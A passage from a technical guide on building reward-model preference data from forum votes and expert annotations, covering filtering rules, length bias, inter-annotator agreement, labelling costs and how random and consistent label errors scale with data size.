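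The probabilities above assume independent votes, and herding breaks that assumption. Suppose, as an extreme case, that voters arrive in groups of ten and everyone in a group copies its first member. A result of 140 to 100 then reflects only 24 decisions, split 14 to 10, and the probability of getting such a lead by luck rises from 0.6% to 27%. Real herding is weaker, but nobody can tell how much weaker from the two totals. The calculation therefore gives only a minimum for the probability of a lead by luck, and a team that wants a z of 2 would be wise to require a higher z.

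### Whether the margin matters in practice

Stanford reached a different conclusion about score margins from Wang and colleagues. Stanford trained a language model on pairs from its cooking subreddit data, once with the ordinary pairs and once with at most five pairs per thread, all with one score at least double the other. The smaller set gave higher accuracy on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5, with little or no loss above that. The cap on pairs per thread may explain some of the gain, because the experiment changed the cap and the score threshold together.

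Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference between the two answers' vote totals and trained a separate reward model on each group. The table gives each model's accuracy on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The tests in RM-Bench include spotting factual errors that its makers inserted into answers.

| Difference in votes | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9% | 75.2% |
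| 3–5 | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 85.2% | 71.1% |

They conclude that the size of the difference doesn't affect performance. That is a little too strong, since the smallest differences lowered the RewardBench score by about five points. But the smallest differences also gave the best result on RM-Bench, and on three other benchmarks the groups differed by three points or less, with no consistent direction. Discarding close pairs on Stack Exchange would therefore have removed a lot of data for no clear gain.

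The two results can both be right. Random label errors largely cancel over many pairs, but the cooking subreddit supplied only about 46,000 training pairs, and many of those could reuse the same comments. Stanford also tested how well its model predicted votes in the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues tested on benchmarks unrelated to votes. Their grouping by vote difference was also crude, since it treats 12 to 1, which is strong evidence, the same as 511 to 500, which is hardly any. A team with tens of thousands of pairs should probably use a margin, and one with millions can try training without it.

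Margins matter more clearly in test data. Lopsided pairs are easier to predict, so removing close pairs from a test set can raise a reward model's accuracy by several points. Stanford recommends reporting accuracy separately for each range of score ratios. Without this breakdown, accuracies on two vote-based test sets with different margins are not comparable.

### Why the preferred post should be the later one

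A label should depend on p, the probability that a reader upvotes the post, and not on how many readers saw it. An earlier post has usually had more readers. If the later post still has more votes, audience size can't explain its lead, so its p must be higher, apart from luck, and the timing rule keeps the pair. If the earlier post has more votes, the cause could be its quality or its head start, so the rule discards the pair.

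Suppose a thread gets 1,000 new readers an hour for ten hours, and all of them read every comment on the page. A comment posted at the start has 10,000 readers. If 4% of them upvote it, it gets 400 upvotes. A second comment, posted two hours later, has 8,000 readers. Whether it gets more upvotes than the first depends on how much they like it.

| Probability of an upvote for the later comment | Its upvotes | Label without the rule | With the rule |
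|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 240 | Earlier comment preferred (correct) | Pair discarded |
| 4.5% | 360 | Earlier comment preferred (wrong) | Pair discarded |
| 6% | 480 | Later comment preferred (correct) | Pair kept |

The later comment has to beat 5% to win, a quarter more than the earlier comment's 4%. The rule removes the wrong label in the second row, but also the correct one in the first. In threads where the best answer came early and stayed on top, it discards every pair of the best answer and a later one.

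(One item in Stanford's own list of rules states the order backwards. Its introduction gives the rule correctly, and so does the data field for the time between the two comments, which counts the seconds from the rejected comment to the preferred one and is never negative.)

The argument depends on the earlier post having had at least as many readers as the later one. This may not be true on a page that sorts comments by votes. If a late comment gets a few quick upvotes and moves to the top, it may have more readers from then on than an older comment further down, and the rule will accept the pair even if the older comment was better. A site that shows the newest posts first causes the same problem.

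The rule also makes every preferred comment in the training set the later one, so a reward model may learn to favor anything typical of late comments. People who post late may write more because they aren't racing to be first, or they may begin by correcting earlier answers. A reward model could then learn to give a high score to a reply that opens with "The other answers are wrong", even when there are no other answers. A team can check for this by training a small classifier to predict from the text alone which of two comments came later. If the classifier is accurate, the reward model could be learning the same cues.

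One alternative, which none of the four recipes uses, is to keep only pairs of comments posted within a few minutes of each other. Neither comment has much of a head start, so the label is usable whichever one won, and the preferred comment isn't always the later one. Few threads are busy enough to supply many such pairs, but they could at least be used to check the rest.

### Balancing length and setting aside test data

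After applying their other rules, Fein and colleagues found that the preferred story was longer in 65.25% of pairs. Readers may enjoy longer stories, or writers may put more work into them. The timing rule could also contribute to the imbalance, if writers who post later take more time. Whatever the cause, a model could be right about 65% of the time by always picking the longer story.

To remove this shortcut, they sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and deleted pairs until the longer story won half the time at every size of difference. For example, if the preferred story was about 200 words longer in 650 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 350, they would delete 300 of the 650. Length alone then no longer predicts which story was preferred. This is better than removing all pairs with a large difference, because the model still trains on pairs where a much shorter story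 won and pairs where a much longer one did.

However, balancing a starting split of 65.25 to 34.75 removes at least 30.5% of the pairs, and may remove some real information with them. Wang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between length and votes on Stack Exchange and considered it natural, since a longer reply usually means more effort. They left the correlation in, and report that models relied on length less as training continued. For technical answers, where a reply may be longer because it covers an extra case, a team could reasonably balance only the test set, to measure how much its model depends on length.

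The last step is to separate test pairs from training pairs. The data should be split by thread, because splitting pairs at random could put the same comment in both sets. Stanford used 90% of threads for training and 5% each for validation and testing. Close variants of one question may still appear in different sets, because Stanford had searched for similar threads.

Fein and colleagues split their data by date, training only on stories from before 2023 and testing only on stories from after 2 January 2023. This is closer to how people use a reward model, which has to score text written after its training data. It also reduces the risk that the underlying language model was already trained on the test stories. But if that model's training text runs into 2024 or later, it may include those stories and their vote counts, so a team that starts from a recent model needs more recent test posts.

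### A test of the filters

LitBench includes one of the few experiments on whether this filtering is worth the lost data. Fein and colleagues trained three reward models from the same 1-billion-parameter language model, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and tested them on the 2,480 pairs of the LitBench test set.

| Training pairs | Rules applied | Accuracy levelled off at |
|---|---|---|
| 395,000 | Minimum of 10 upvotes, margin | About 65% |
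| 1.03 million | Timing rule, margin | About 70% |
| 43,827 | All of the above, plus length limits and balancing | Higher than both |

The fully filtered set won with a ninth as many pairs as the smaller of the two loose sets. More data would not have closed the gap, since both loose versions had stopped improving. (Fein and colleagues also report 78% for their best Bradley–Terry model, but that model has 8 billion parameters, so the figure says nothing about the filters.)

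The set of 1.03 million pairs did better than the set without the timing rule, even though it had no minimum number of votes and so must have contained many labels based on only a few people's votes. This is encouraging for the timing rule, and it fits the idea that random errors do less harm than errors that always point the same way. The comparison isn't clean, because the two sets also differ in size and in the vote minimum. Training a fourth model on the 395,000 pairs with only the timing rule added would have tested the rule directly.

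The model trained on 1.03 million pairs had also learned to prefer the longer story in most cases. This lowers its accuracy here because Fein and colleagues had balanced the test set for length. Suppose the model gets 90% of pairs right when the longer story won and 50% when the shorter story won. It would score 70% on a balanced test, but 76% on a test where the longer story won at the original rate of 65.25%.

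The experiment's main weakness is that Fein and colleagues applied the same filters to the test set as to the winning training set. In both sets, the preferred story came later, the vote totals were well apart, and length didn't help predict which story was preferred. The other two models were trained on pairs selected differently from those in the test set, so they would probably have lost some accuracy even if their training labels had been just as good. The experiment shows that training on filtered votes is better than training on unfiltered votes for predicting filtered votes, but it doesn't test whether the filters bring labels closer to literary quality.

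In Fein and colleagues' human study, crowdworkers judged stories ranked only by a model trained on the filtered pairs, so their choices can't show whether models trained on the looser sets would have done worse. A blind audit would settle this if all three models then had to predict the readers' choices.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, Fein and colleagues looked for other evidence about what the filtered votes reflect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a text's numerical representation into separate features, many of which a person can name. A simple model using only these features predicted 61.2% of held-out preferences. The most influential features included introspection, emotional resonance, shifts in tone and stories that comment on their own structure. Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes reflect aspects of writing quality and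 not just popularity. The result does suggest that the preferences are related to the writing, but emotional resonance is also what one would expect of a popular story. And 61.2% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so most of what decided the votes remains unexplained. The paper does not report the same analysis for unfiltered pairs, which would have shown whether the filters changed anything.

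### Cleaning votes with another reward model

Another way to clean vote pairs is to delete those that an existing reward model ranks differently from the voters. Wang and colleagues tried this with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Filtering raised accuracy on RewardBench from 69.0% to 85.4% for Quora pairs, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% for Stack Exchange pairs. In a larger trial with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, filtering with this model, a second one, or both changed the result by at most one point.

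The improvement on Quora is less impressive than it looks, because the filter keeps only pairs on which the voters and the filtering model agree. The filtering model could therefore have given all of these pairs the same labels without any votes. The votes affect only which pairs are in the set.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the pairs that the filter had thrown out, keeping the voters' labels. These models picked the better response on RewardBench only 16% to 20% of the time, far below chance, and reversing their choices would have given 80% to 84%. The filter had selected exactly the pairs whose labels contradict the 72-billion-parameter model, which itself scores 91.9% on that benchmark. Training on these pairs teaches a model to disagree with one that is usually right on RewardBench, so the low scores were almost inevitable and don't show that the voters were wrong.

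Wang and colleagues decided against the filter for WorldPM because they thought apparent contradictions in the votes can be real human preferences. The filter gained almost nothing on Stack Exchange, so their decision is easy to defend there. The choice is harder for a site like Quora, but a team that trusts another reward model enough to let it override the votes should consider using it to label the pairs from the start, and should describe the resulting dataset as machine-labelled.

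### Access to votes and their future supply

Even if votes make good labels, a team might not have the right to use them. Askell and colleagues used two public downloads, the Stack Exchange data dump and the Pushshift archive of Reddit posts. Stanford collected its comments directly from Reddit. It said in a 2023 note that it had followed the terms of Reddit's API but had no written agreement with the company. Under the terms it quotes, users own what they post, and Reddit grants a revocable licence to "copy and display" it. That licence does not obviously cover training a commercial reward model.

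Before releasing LitBench, Fein and colleagues asked Reddit what its terms allowed, but they had received no answer when they submitted the paper. They published the test set as a list of comment identifiers, with code that fetches the stories from Reddit. This respects writers who later delete their work, but the benchmark depends on continued access to the stories. As stories disappear, teams that download the test set a year apart may test on different pairs.

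The researchers took their training stories from an existing collection under the permissive MIT licence. They acknowledge that Reddit's users keep the copyright in their comments. The person who compiled a collection can't normally license rights that belong to the writers, so a permissive licence on a downloaded vote set doesn't settle whether a company may train on it. Sites also change their terms, so the wording from 2023 doesn't show what Reddit permits today. Before collecting or downloading anything, a team should read each site's current terms and get legal advice on them.

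The posts themselves are changing too. Everything in SHP, and every training story in LitBench, dates from before 2023, when few people were posting text from chatbots. A language model may have written a more recent post, even if a person's name is on it. Votes on machine-written posts could be closer to the task than votes on human comments, since a reward model in use mostly scores machine-written text. But nobody has labelled which posts are machine-written. If voters on a site come to dislike anything that sounds like a chatbot, a reward model trained on their votes may learn to penalise that style regardless of content.

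This also complicates splitting by date. Newer test posts are less likely to be in a language model's training text, but a language model is more likely to have written them. LitBench's test stories are all from after the start of 2023, so a language model could have written some of them. If a team keeps the posting date with every pair, it can test its reward model on older and newer posts separately and compare the results.

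## Collecting expert labels

A team that collects expert labels can choose the judges and the criteria they use, which it can't do with community votes, but it has to pay for every judgement. The team first defines what makes one response better than another, recruits and screens judges, and writes guidelines for them. Several judges then compare each pair of responses, and the team measures how well they agree and decides what to do with the pairs they dispute.

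Nvidia has documented this process in detail. For HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference, trained annotators judged general prompts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. The table reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
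|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025 |
| Annotators | About 1,000, all in the US | From the same project | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions |
| Task | Rate each response | Compare two responses | Compare two responses |
| Judgements per item | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Agreement | 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end | 0.489 at first, 0.878 at the end | 0.890 at the end |
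| Size after filtering | 10,681 prompts | 7,118 pairs | 40,476 pairs, including ties |
| Best reward model at the time | 92.0% on RewardBench | 94.1% on RewardBench | 82.4% on RM-Bench, 73.7% on JudgeBench |

The scores in the last row are historical. The first two led the RewardBench leaderboard when Nvidia published them, but by 2025 the best models scored above 95% and Wang and colleagues no longer considered the benchmark useful. They switched to RM-Bench and to JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

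More careful annotation seems to have produced a better reward model. The same 70-billion-parameter language model reached 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, which had more than one annotator rate each response, but only 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which had one. HelpSteer2 also had responses from stronger and more varied models, so the improvement can't be due entirely to the extra annotators.

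### Criteria, judges and guidelines

The question "Which response is better?" is too vague for most specialist work. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to write seven principles for judging a counsellor's reply. Four of them, including clarity and avoiding harmful language, would suit almost any assistant. Under the other three, a reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts, support their control over their decisions, and fit the stage of change they have reached. A lay reader might prefer a reply that simply tells the client what to do, even though such a reply does badly on at least one of these three.

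For HelpSteer3, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge prompts in other languages. Candidates for the original HelpSteer had to take a training course and pass trial assignments, and a team hiring specialists would do well to require both in addition to a degree. The HelpSteer3 annotators could search the web to check claims but could not use language models. Without such a rule, a team could end up paying specialists for a chatbot's labels.

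Guidelines usually need revision once labelling starts. While collecting HelpSteer2, Wang et al. and their contractor had to decide whether a coherent response must also fit the earlier turns of a conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt itself was unclear. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as they clarified the guidelines. They also removed unreliable annotators and outlying ratings during this time, so we can't tell how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

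Direct comparisons can also reveal differences that ratings miss, since two responses can both deserve 3 out of 5 even though one is better. Wang and colleagues had annotators compare equally rated responses directly and found a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. They offered no "equally good" option because they wanted annotators to look for small differences, but annotators could reject a pair if neither response was worth considering.

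Annotators also said whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. Multiplying each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, respectively, raised RewardBench accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This could be a bias towards whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in random order keeps stronger models from systematically appearing second and stops any order bias from favouring a particular model.

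A short reason with each choice is also useful, because a judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. But reasons have proved hard to train on. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a model trained to write the annotators' reasons before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict in the same format scored 90.0%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had more success with HelpSteer3's reasons in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They studied reward models that write a critique before choosing, and estimate that 20% to 30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique. A model's accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs improved when they rewarded it for making the same main points as the human annotators as well as for choosing correctly. Another language model judged whether the points matched, a method the researchers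 validated on only 49 examples. A team can also use the reasons to find out why judges disagree, even if it never trains on them.

### What an agreement figure hides

Nvidia used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

> κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step difference on the scale counts four times as much as a one-step difference. This suits ratings but can mislead for preference pairs. If one annotator finds the first response slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, their labels are adjacent on the scale, so kappa treats the disagreement as small. In the Bradley–Terry loss, however, the two labels name opposite winners. A team should therefore also report how often two judges picked the same winner.

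Filtering also raises kappa, without making the annotators any more consistent. In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgements. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each task and dropped the task if those three spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the tasks whose average rounded to zero then raised it to 0.878.

Any five judgements will pass the rule that the three most similar must be within two points of each other. The scale runs from −3 to −1 for the first response and from 1 to 3 for the second, with no zero, so at least three of the five must favour the same response, and those three can't be more than two points apart. Five people who each chose by rolling a die would pass every time, though some of their tasks would then be dropped because the average rounded to zero. Judgements of −3, −2, −2, 3 and 3 would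 produce the label "the first response is better", and the training data would leave out the judgements of the two people who strongly preferred the second.

Filtering can still be sensible. The HelpSteer2 team and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations, and some of those were surely careless. But the final kappa measures agreement only among the judgements that were kept, so a buyer should ask for the pre-filtering kappa and the share of judgements removed.

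### Disputed pairs

Discarding disputed pairs makes sense if the disagreement comes from a mistake. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked whether it usually does. They used individual judgements from HelpSteer2, including those left out of the published set, and from MultiPref, which also has several judgements per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight.

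The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded one or more likely causes for each. Length contributed to 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes and 38% of the MultiPref disputes, while errors in a response contributed to only 24% and 14%. Other causes were unclear prompts, formatting and taste. For example, when asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either answer.

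A reward model trained on combined labels doesn't learn which pairs annotators disagree about. On HelpSteer2, one such model scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. The policy therefore gets nearly as much reward for satisfying one side of a disagreement as for giving an answer everyone prefers.

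Teams can use disagreement between annotators to train reward models. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) ranked MultiPref pairs by how well their four annotators agreed, and trained the reward model to give a wider score gap to pairs with more agreement. This raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched that method's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

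*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates each annotator's reliability during training and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. On MultiPref, it found a reliable majority and a smaller group to downweight, and the resulting policies improved. The method risks downweighting the only annotator who knows the subject, since that person may disagree with the others as often as a careless annotator does. Including a few pairs with known correct answers would help tell the two apart.

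However a team handles disagreements between annotators, it should keep every individual judgement with an anonymous code for the annotator. It can then try a different way of handling them later without paying for the labels again.

### Specialists and crowd workers on the same pairs

MultiPref also allows crowd and expert labels to be compared directly, because two ordinary crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Jha, 2026), compares the two groups' labels. Its main analysis covers only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, which avoids having to resolve disagreements within a group. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs, counting "tie" as a label, and named opposite winners in 9.2%.

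It is tempting to read the 9.2% as the effect of expertise, but two groups with the same skill would also differ sometimes. The model of independent mistakes from the blind audit gives an idea of how often. If nobody calls a tie and every judge in both groups finds the better response with probability s, the probability that two unanimous pairs of judges name opposite winners is

> 2s²(1 − s)² / (s² + (1 − s)²)²

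For s = 0.82 this is about 9%, even if the groups do not differ. Jha also reports that the two experts labelling a pair gave it different labels 50.1% of the time. Ordinary disagreement between individuals could therefore explain much of the difference between the groups.

Three language models used as judges all agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which hints at a systematic difference between the two groups. The experts may have noticed things that the crowd workers and the models missed, but the same result would appear if the crowd workers were more consistent. Jha does not identify the cause. Training one reward model on each group's labels and testing both on questions with known answers would give stronger evidence.

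Crowd workers and experts ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order, so crowd workers, who are cheaper, might be enough for choosing between models that clearly differ in quality. But a reward model trains on the individual labels, where the two groups still disagree.

Specialists may have a larger advantage when the criteria come from their own field. In *What Users Cannot See*, a 2026 study of emotional support from language models, two experts reached a kappa of 0.80 on how much a response soothes the user, 0.69 on how much it helps the user see the situation differently, and only 0.40 on endorsement. Agreement among lay raters on the same three qualities ranged from 0.08 to 0.27, measured with a different statistic. The exact gap therefore means little, but lay raters clearly struggled to rate these qualities consistently.

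### General reward models in a specialist domain

The seven counselling principles come from a project that tests how well general reward models perform in a single domain. Zhang and colleagues collected about 26,500 messages from people seeking help and had 20 language models reply as therapists, with four models answering each message. The resulting dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference (PsyCoPref), contains about 36,700 preference pairs.

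Specialists helped write the standard, but OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the pairs. It scored every reply on each of the seven principles, and the reply with the higher average became the preferred one if the gap was at least a point. Two professional psychotherapists then checked 200 pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 92% of them and the other on 85%, and the therapists agreed with each other on 87%. The test below uses the same kind of label.

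| Reward model | Accuracy on counselling pairs |
|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters, general data | 57.9% |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters, general data | 69.2% |
| Nvidia, 70 billion parameters, general data | 87.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer2 | 81.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer2 and counselling pairs | 97.5% |

The first three models all ranked highly on RewardBench, but one did little better than chance on counselling, so a good general score does not guarantee good performance in a specialist domain. The Nvidia model did much better, matching the labels about as often as the therapists had.

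The 97.5% figure needs more caution because it is higher than either therapist's agreement with the labels. This suggests that the model learned how GPT-4o scores replies as well as whatever counsellors value. The test pairs may also be easier than the ones the therapists saw, since each pairs the best-scoring reply to a message with the worst. To find out whether the counselling data helped, a team would need a test set labelled by therapists.

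*PRMB* (2026) is a benchmark for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In each pair, the preferred response is what a counsellor wrote in the source case, and the rejected one comes from a language model. Three licensed practitioners chose the counsellor's response in 86%, 92% and 94% of 200 sampled pairs. But because the preferred response is always the human one, a reward model could do well by recognising human writing, without judging the counselling.

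### What expert labels cost

Specialists in the long-form answer study needed 15 to 30 minutes per question. At that rate, 10,000 judgements would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, and three judgements for each of 10,000 pairs would take 7,500 to 15,000 hours.

HelpSteer2-Preference filtered out 10% of its tasks because the judgements were too far apart, and 22% of the rest because the average judgement rounded to zero. If a specialist project lost the same shares, 10,000 pairs would shrink to about 7,000, and each usable pair would take roughly one to two hours of specialist time. At an assumed $50 an hour, the judgements would cost $375,000 to $750,000, or roughly $50 to $110 per usable pair, excluding recruitment, training and review.

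A team can save money by asking for a third judgement only when the first two disagree. When judges choose between two responses, a third judge can't overturn two who agree, so the majority label is the same as it would be with three judgements. If specialists agree 80% of the time, the average falls to 2.2 judgements per pair and the total to between 5,500 and 11,000 hours. However, the team can no longer tell a unanimous result from one where the third judge would have disagreed, and Kaufmann and colleagues' result suggests that this distinction is useful in training.

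Having specialists judge only the pairs that need them can also save money. They might label medical questions while trained annotators handle general ones. Simpler questions may take far less than 15 minutes, so a pilot with 50 pairs would give a better estimate of labeling time than any published figure.

### When experts share a bias

Expert labels, like votes, can contain consistent errors, and the guidelines may cause them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told the programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed common style rules, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these labels picked the right answer in 94.0% of RM-Bench tests where the correct response was longer or more heavily formatted, but in only 52.2% of tests where the wrong response was.

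On JudgeBench's coding problems, where only correctness counts, this model scored 54.8%, while a model trained on the science labels scored 66.7%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 42 problems, so the gap is about five problems and could be luck. Wang and colleagues think the style instructions probably caused the poor coding result. The instructions were reasonable for real software, which somebody has to maintain, but the labels would not have suited a team that wanted to check whether programs work, even though the labelers were well qualified.

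Labels can also differ between contractors. Annotators from Scale AI usually rated one response better or much better, while those from Translated, who handled the other languages, more often rated it only slightly better. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or Translated's prompts may have been easier. In either case, a reward model that gives extra weight to strong preferences would learn more from Scale AI's pairs.

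Paid judges evidently also favor answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a comparison of preferred and rejected answers from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on anonymous models' answers, and from HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers. Three language models graded the answers, and all three found the preferred answers more agreeable in both sets. Some of that agreement may be justified, since users are often right.

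The prompts can also cover a narrow range of requests. Over 95% of the HelpSteer2 prompts came from a site where ChatGPT users chose to share their conversations. Even careful annotation gives a reward model no information about requests the annotators never saw.

Wang and colleagues, who trained WorldPM on forum votes, argue more generally that preference modelling should rely as little as possible on the subjective judgement of a small number of people. As they added vote pairs, their models got steadily better at spotting deliberate flaws in responses, and the larger ones also improved on questions with correct answers. They found no such trend on tests of subjective preference, which they say include HelpSteer2. They attribute this to some of these tests rewarding a particular style, such as longer answers, while the models were becoming less sensitive to style.

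This is a fair warning about taste. If three people decide whether a poem is good, the label depends heavily on which three the team hired. But the missing trend doesn't show that the annotators were wrong. Votes may simply contain little information about what those annotators valued, in which case more votes wouldn't help. Style also seems a poor explanation for HelpSteer2 in particular, where ratings of helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of correctness and only 0.06 with ratings of verbosity. (The same people gave all these ratings, so an annotator who liked a response may have marked it up on correctness too.)

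Votes don't always reflect many people's judgement. A vote set as a whole draws on far more people than HelpSteer2's 1,000 annotators, but a single Stack Exchange label may rest on seven votes, while a HelpSteer2 label rests on three to five judgements by people who had to read both responses. For some questions, a few experts are also better evidence than a large group of voters. Two pharmacists, for example, are better evidence about a safe dose than 200 readers who have never prescribed anything. Wang and colleagues still used annotators' judgements when they fine-tuned WorldPM on HelpSteer2.

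## Choosing how much data to use

Adding more labels of the same kind can improve a reward model if their errors are random, but it won't correct consistent errors. A team can enlarge a vote set a hundredfold at little cost, so it should first check which kind of error the votes contain.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Suppose that a judge comparing answers A and B prefers A with probability p, and that chance then flips the label with probability e. The label marks A if the judge preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the judge preferred B and a flip occurred:

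> P(label marks A) = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If e is below one half, this probability rises with p, and it is above 50% exactly when p is. With e = 0.3, a true preference of 73% becomes 59% in the labels. The model will score A and B too close together, but with enough data it will rank them correctly.

Random errors still make each label less valuable. They shrink the preference's distance from 50% by a factor of 1 − 2e, so the number of labels it takes to detect the preference grows by a factor of about

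> 1 / (1 − 2e)²

This comes to 2.8 times as many labels for e = 0.2, 6.3 times for e = 0.3 and 25 times for e = 0.4. That may be acceptable for votes, but hardly for labels that take a specialist half an hour each.

(Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones, so the scores no longer fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, labels with 30% flips imply leads of 0.63 and 0.63, but a lead of only 0.81 for A over C. No single set of scores can match all three, although the order is still clear.)

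Now suppose that no label is flipped, but voters reward appeal as well as quality. They choose between answers according to

> score = quality + c × appeal

where c is the weight they give to appeal. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's scores equal these sums, apart from a constant for each prompt. With more votes, the model gets closer to the sum, and never to quality alone.

The next table compares the two kinds of error in an invented case. A is one point higher in quality than B, so judges who cared only about quality would prefer A 73% of the time. With random errors, 30% of the labels are flipped at random. With consistent errors, B has three points more appeal and c is 0.5, so voters rate B half a point higher than A overall.

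| Labels on pairs like this one | Share for A, random errors | Share for A, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59%, give or take 10 points | 38%, give or take 10 points |
| 10,000 | 59%, give or take 1 point | 38%, give or take 1 point |

If labels have random errors, 100 of them are not quite enough to determine which answer is better, but 10,000 are. The extra 9,900 labels don't help when the errors are consistent, because they only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

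More votes can still help at first when voters reward appeal, because the sum partly reflects quality. But accuracy then has a ceiling. If differences in quality and in appeal are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, the share of pairs in which the answer with the higher sum is also the better one is

> 1 − arctan(c) / π

The ceiling is 85% for c = 0.5, 75% for c = 1 and 65% for c = 2, regardless of the number of votes. Testing on held-out votes won't reveal it, because those votes favor appeal in the same way.

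### Fifteen million pairs

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested how training on more votes affects reward models. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, which had done best in their comparison of forums. Each model went through the data once, and they measured its Bradley–Terry loss on 12 other test sets during training.

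| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets): factual errors, or answers that read well but are off-topic or incomplete | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Correct answers (6 sets): programming, mathematics, knowledge, exact instructions | No improvement on any set | Fell slightly on two sets, rose on some harder ones | Loss fell throughout |
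| Preferences (3 sets): labels from Chatbot Arena visitors, HelpSteer2 annotators and GPT-4 | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

Where the loss fell, it roughly followed a power law:

> loss = a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of training pairs. Each doubling of n then lowers the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.1, for instance, a doubling would lower it by 7%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many pairs. Improvement of this kind is dependable but becomes expensive quickly, even with free labels.

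The results on planted flaws are the best evidence for large vote sets. Based on these results, Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may give high scores to polished but wrong answers because they were trained on too little data. In the tests with correct answers, however, only the largest model improved throughout, so if a 7-billion-parameter model stops improving, the reason may be its size rather than the votes.

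Wang and colleagues also report that the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. They call this a "moment of epiphany" and take it as a sign that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. But they report it for a single run and don't test that interpretation separately, so it is a poor reason to collect 13 million pairs.

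More votes made some safety results worse. The models got better at handling harmful requests and then levelled off, but late in training their loss rose on harmless requests that look dangerous. Wang and colleagues give the example of questions about weapons in a video game. On another set of safety labels, the loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. Stack Exchange voters probably see few such requests, so their votes may teach a model little about how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

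### Can style explain the flat results?

To check their explanation that the preference tests reward style, Wang and colleagues combined the reward model's scores with four measures of it:

> combined difference = α × (difference in scores) + β₁ × (length) + β₂ × (lists) + β₃ × (headings) + β₄ × (bold text)

The last four terms are also differences between the two responses, each divided by the pair's total. For a 300-token response paired with a 100-token one, the length difference would be (300 − 100) / 400, or 0.5, before a final normalisation. The researchers chose α and the four βs to predict the test labels as well as possible, then repeated the fit with all the βs set to zero. If the test judges liked long answers and the reward model didn't, including the length term would correct for this and lower the loss.

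This happened with the labels from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the effect of the style terms grew with more training and larger models. With the HelpSteer2 labels, the style terms hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues attribute this to HelpSteer2's strict quality control.

They also used held-out Stack Exchange pairs to test how the models learned to use length. Early in training, accuracy was already 82% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% on pairs where it was shorter. The models therefore chose the longer answer 82% of the time when voters had preferred it, and 43% of the time when they hadn't. If the models had ignored length, the two accuracies should have been about equal.

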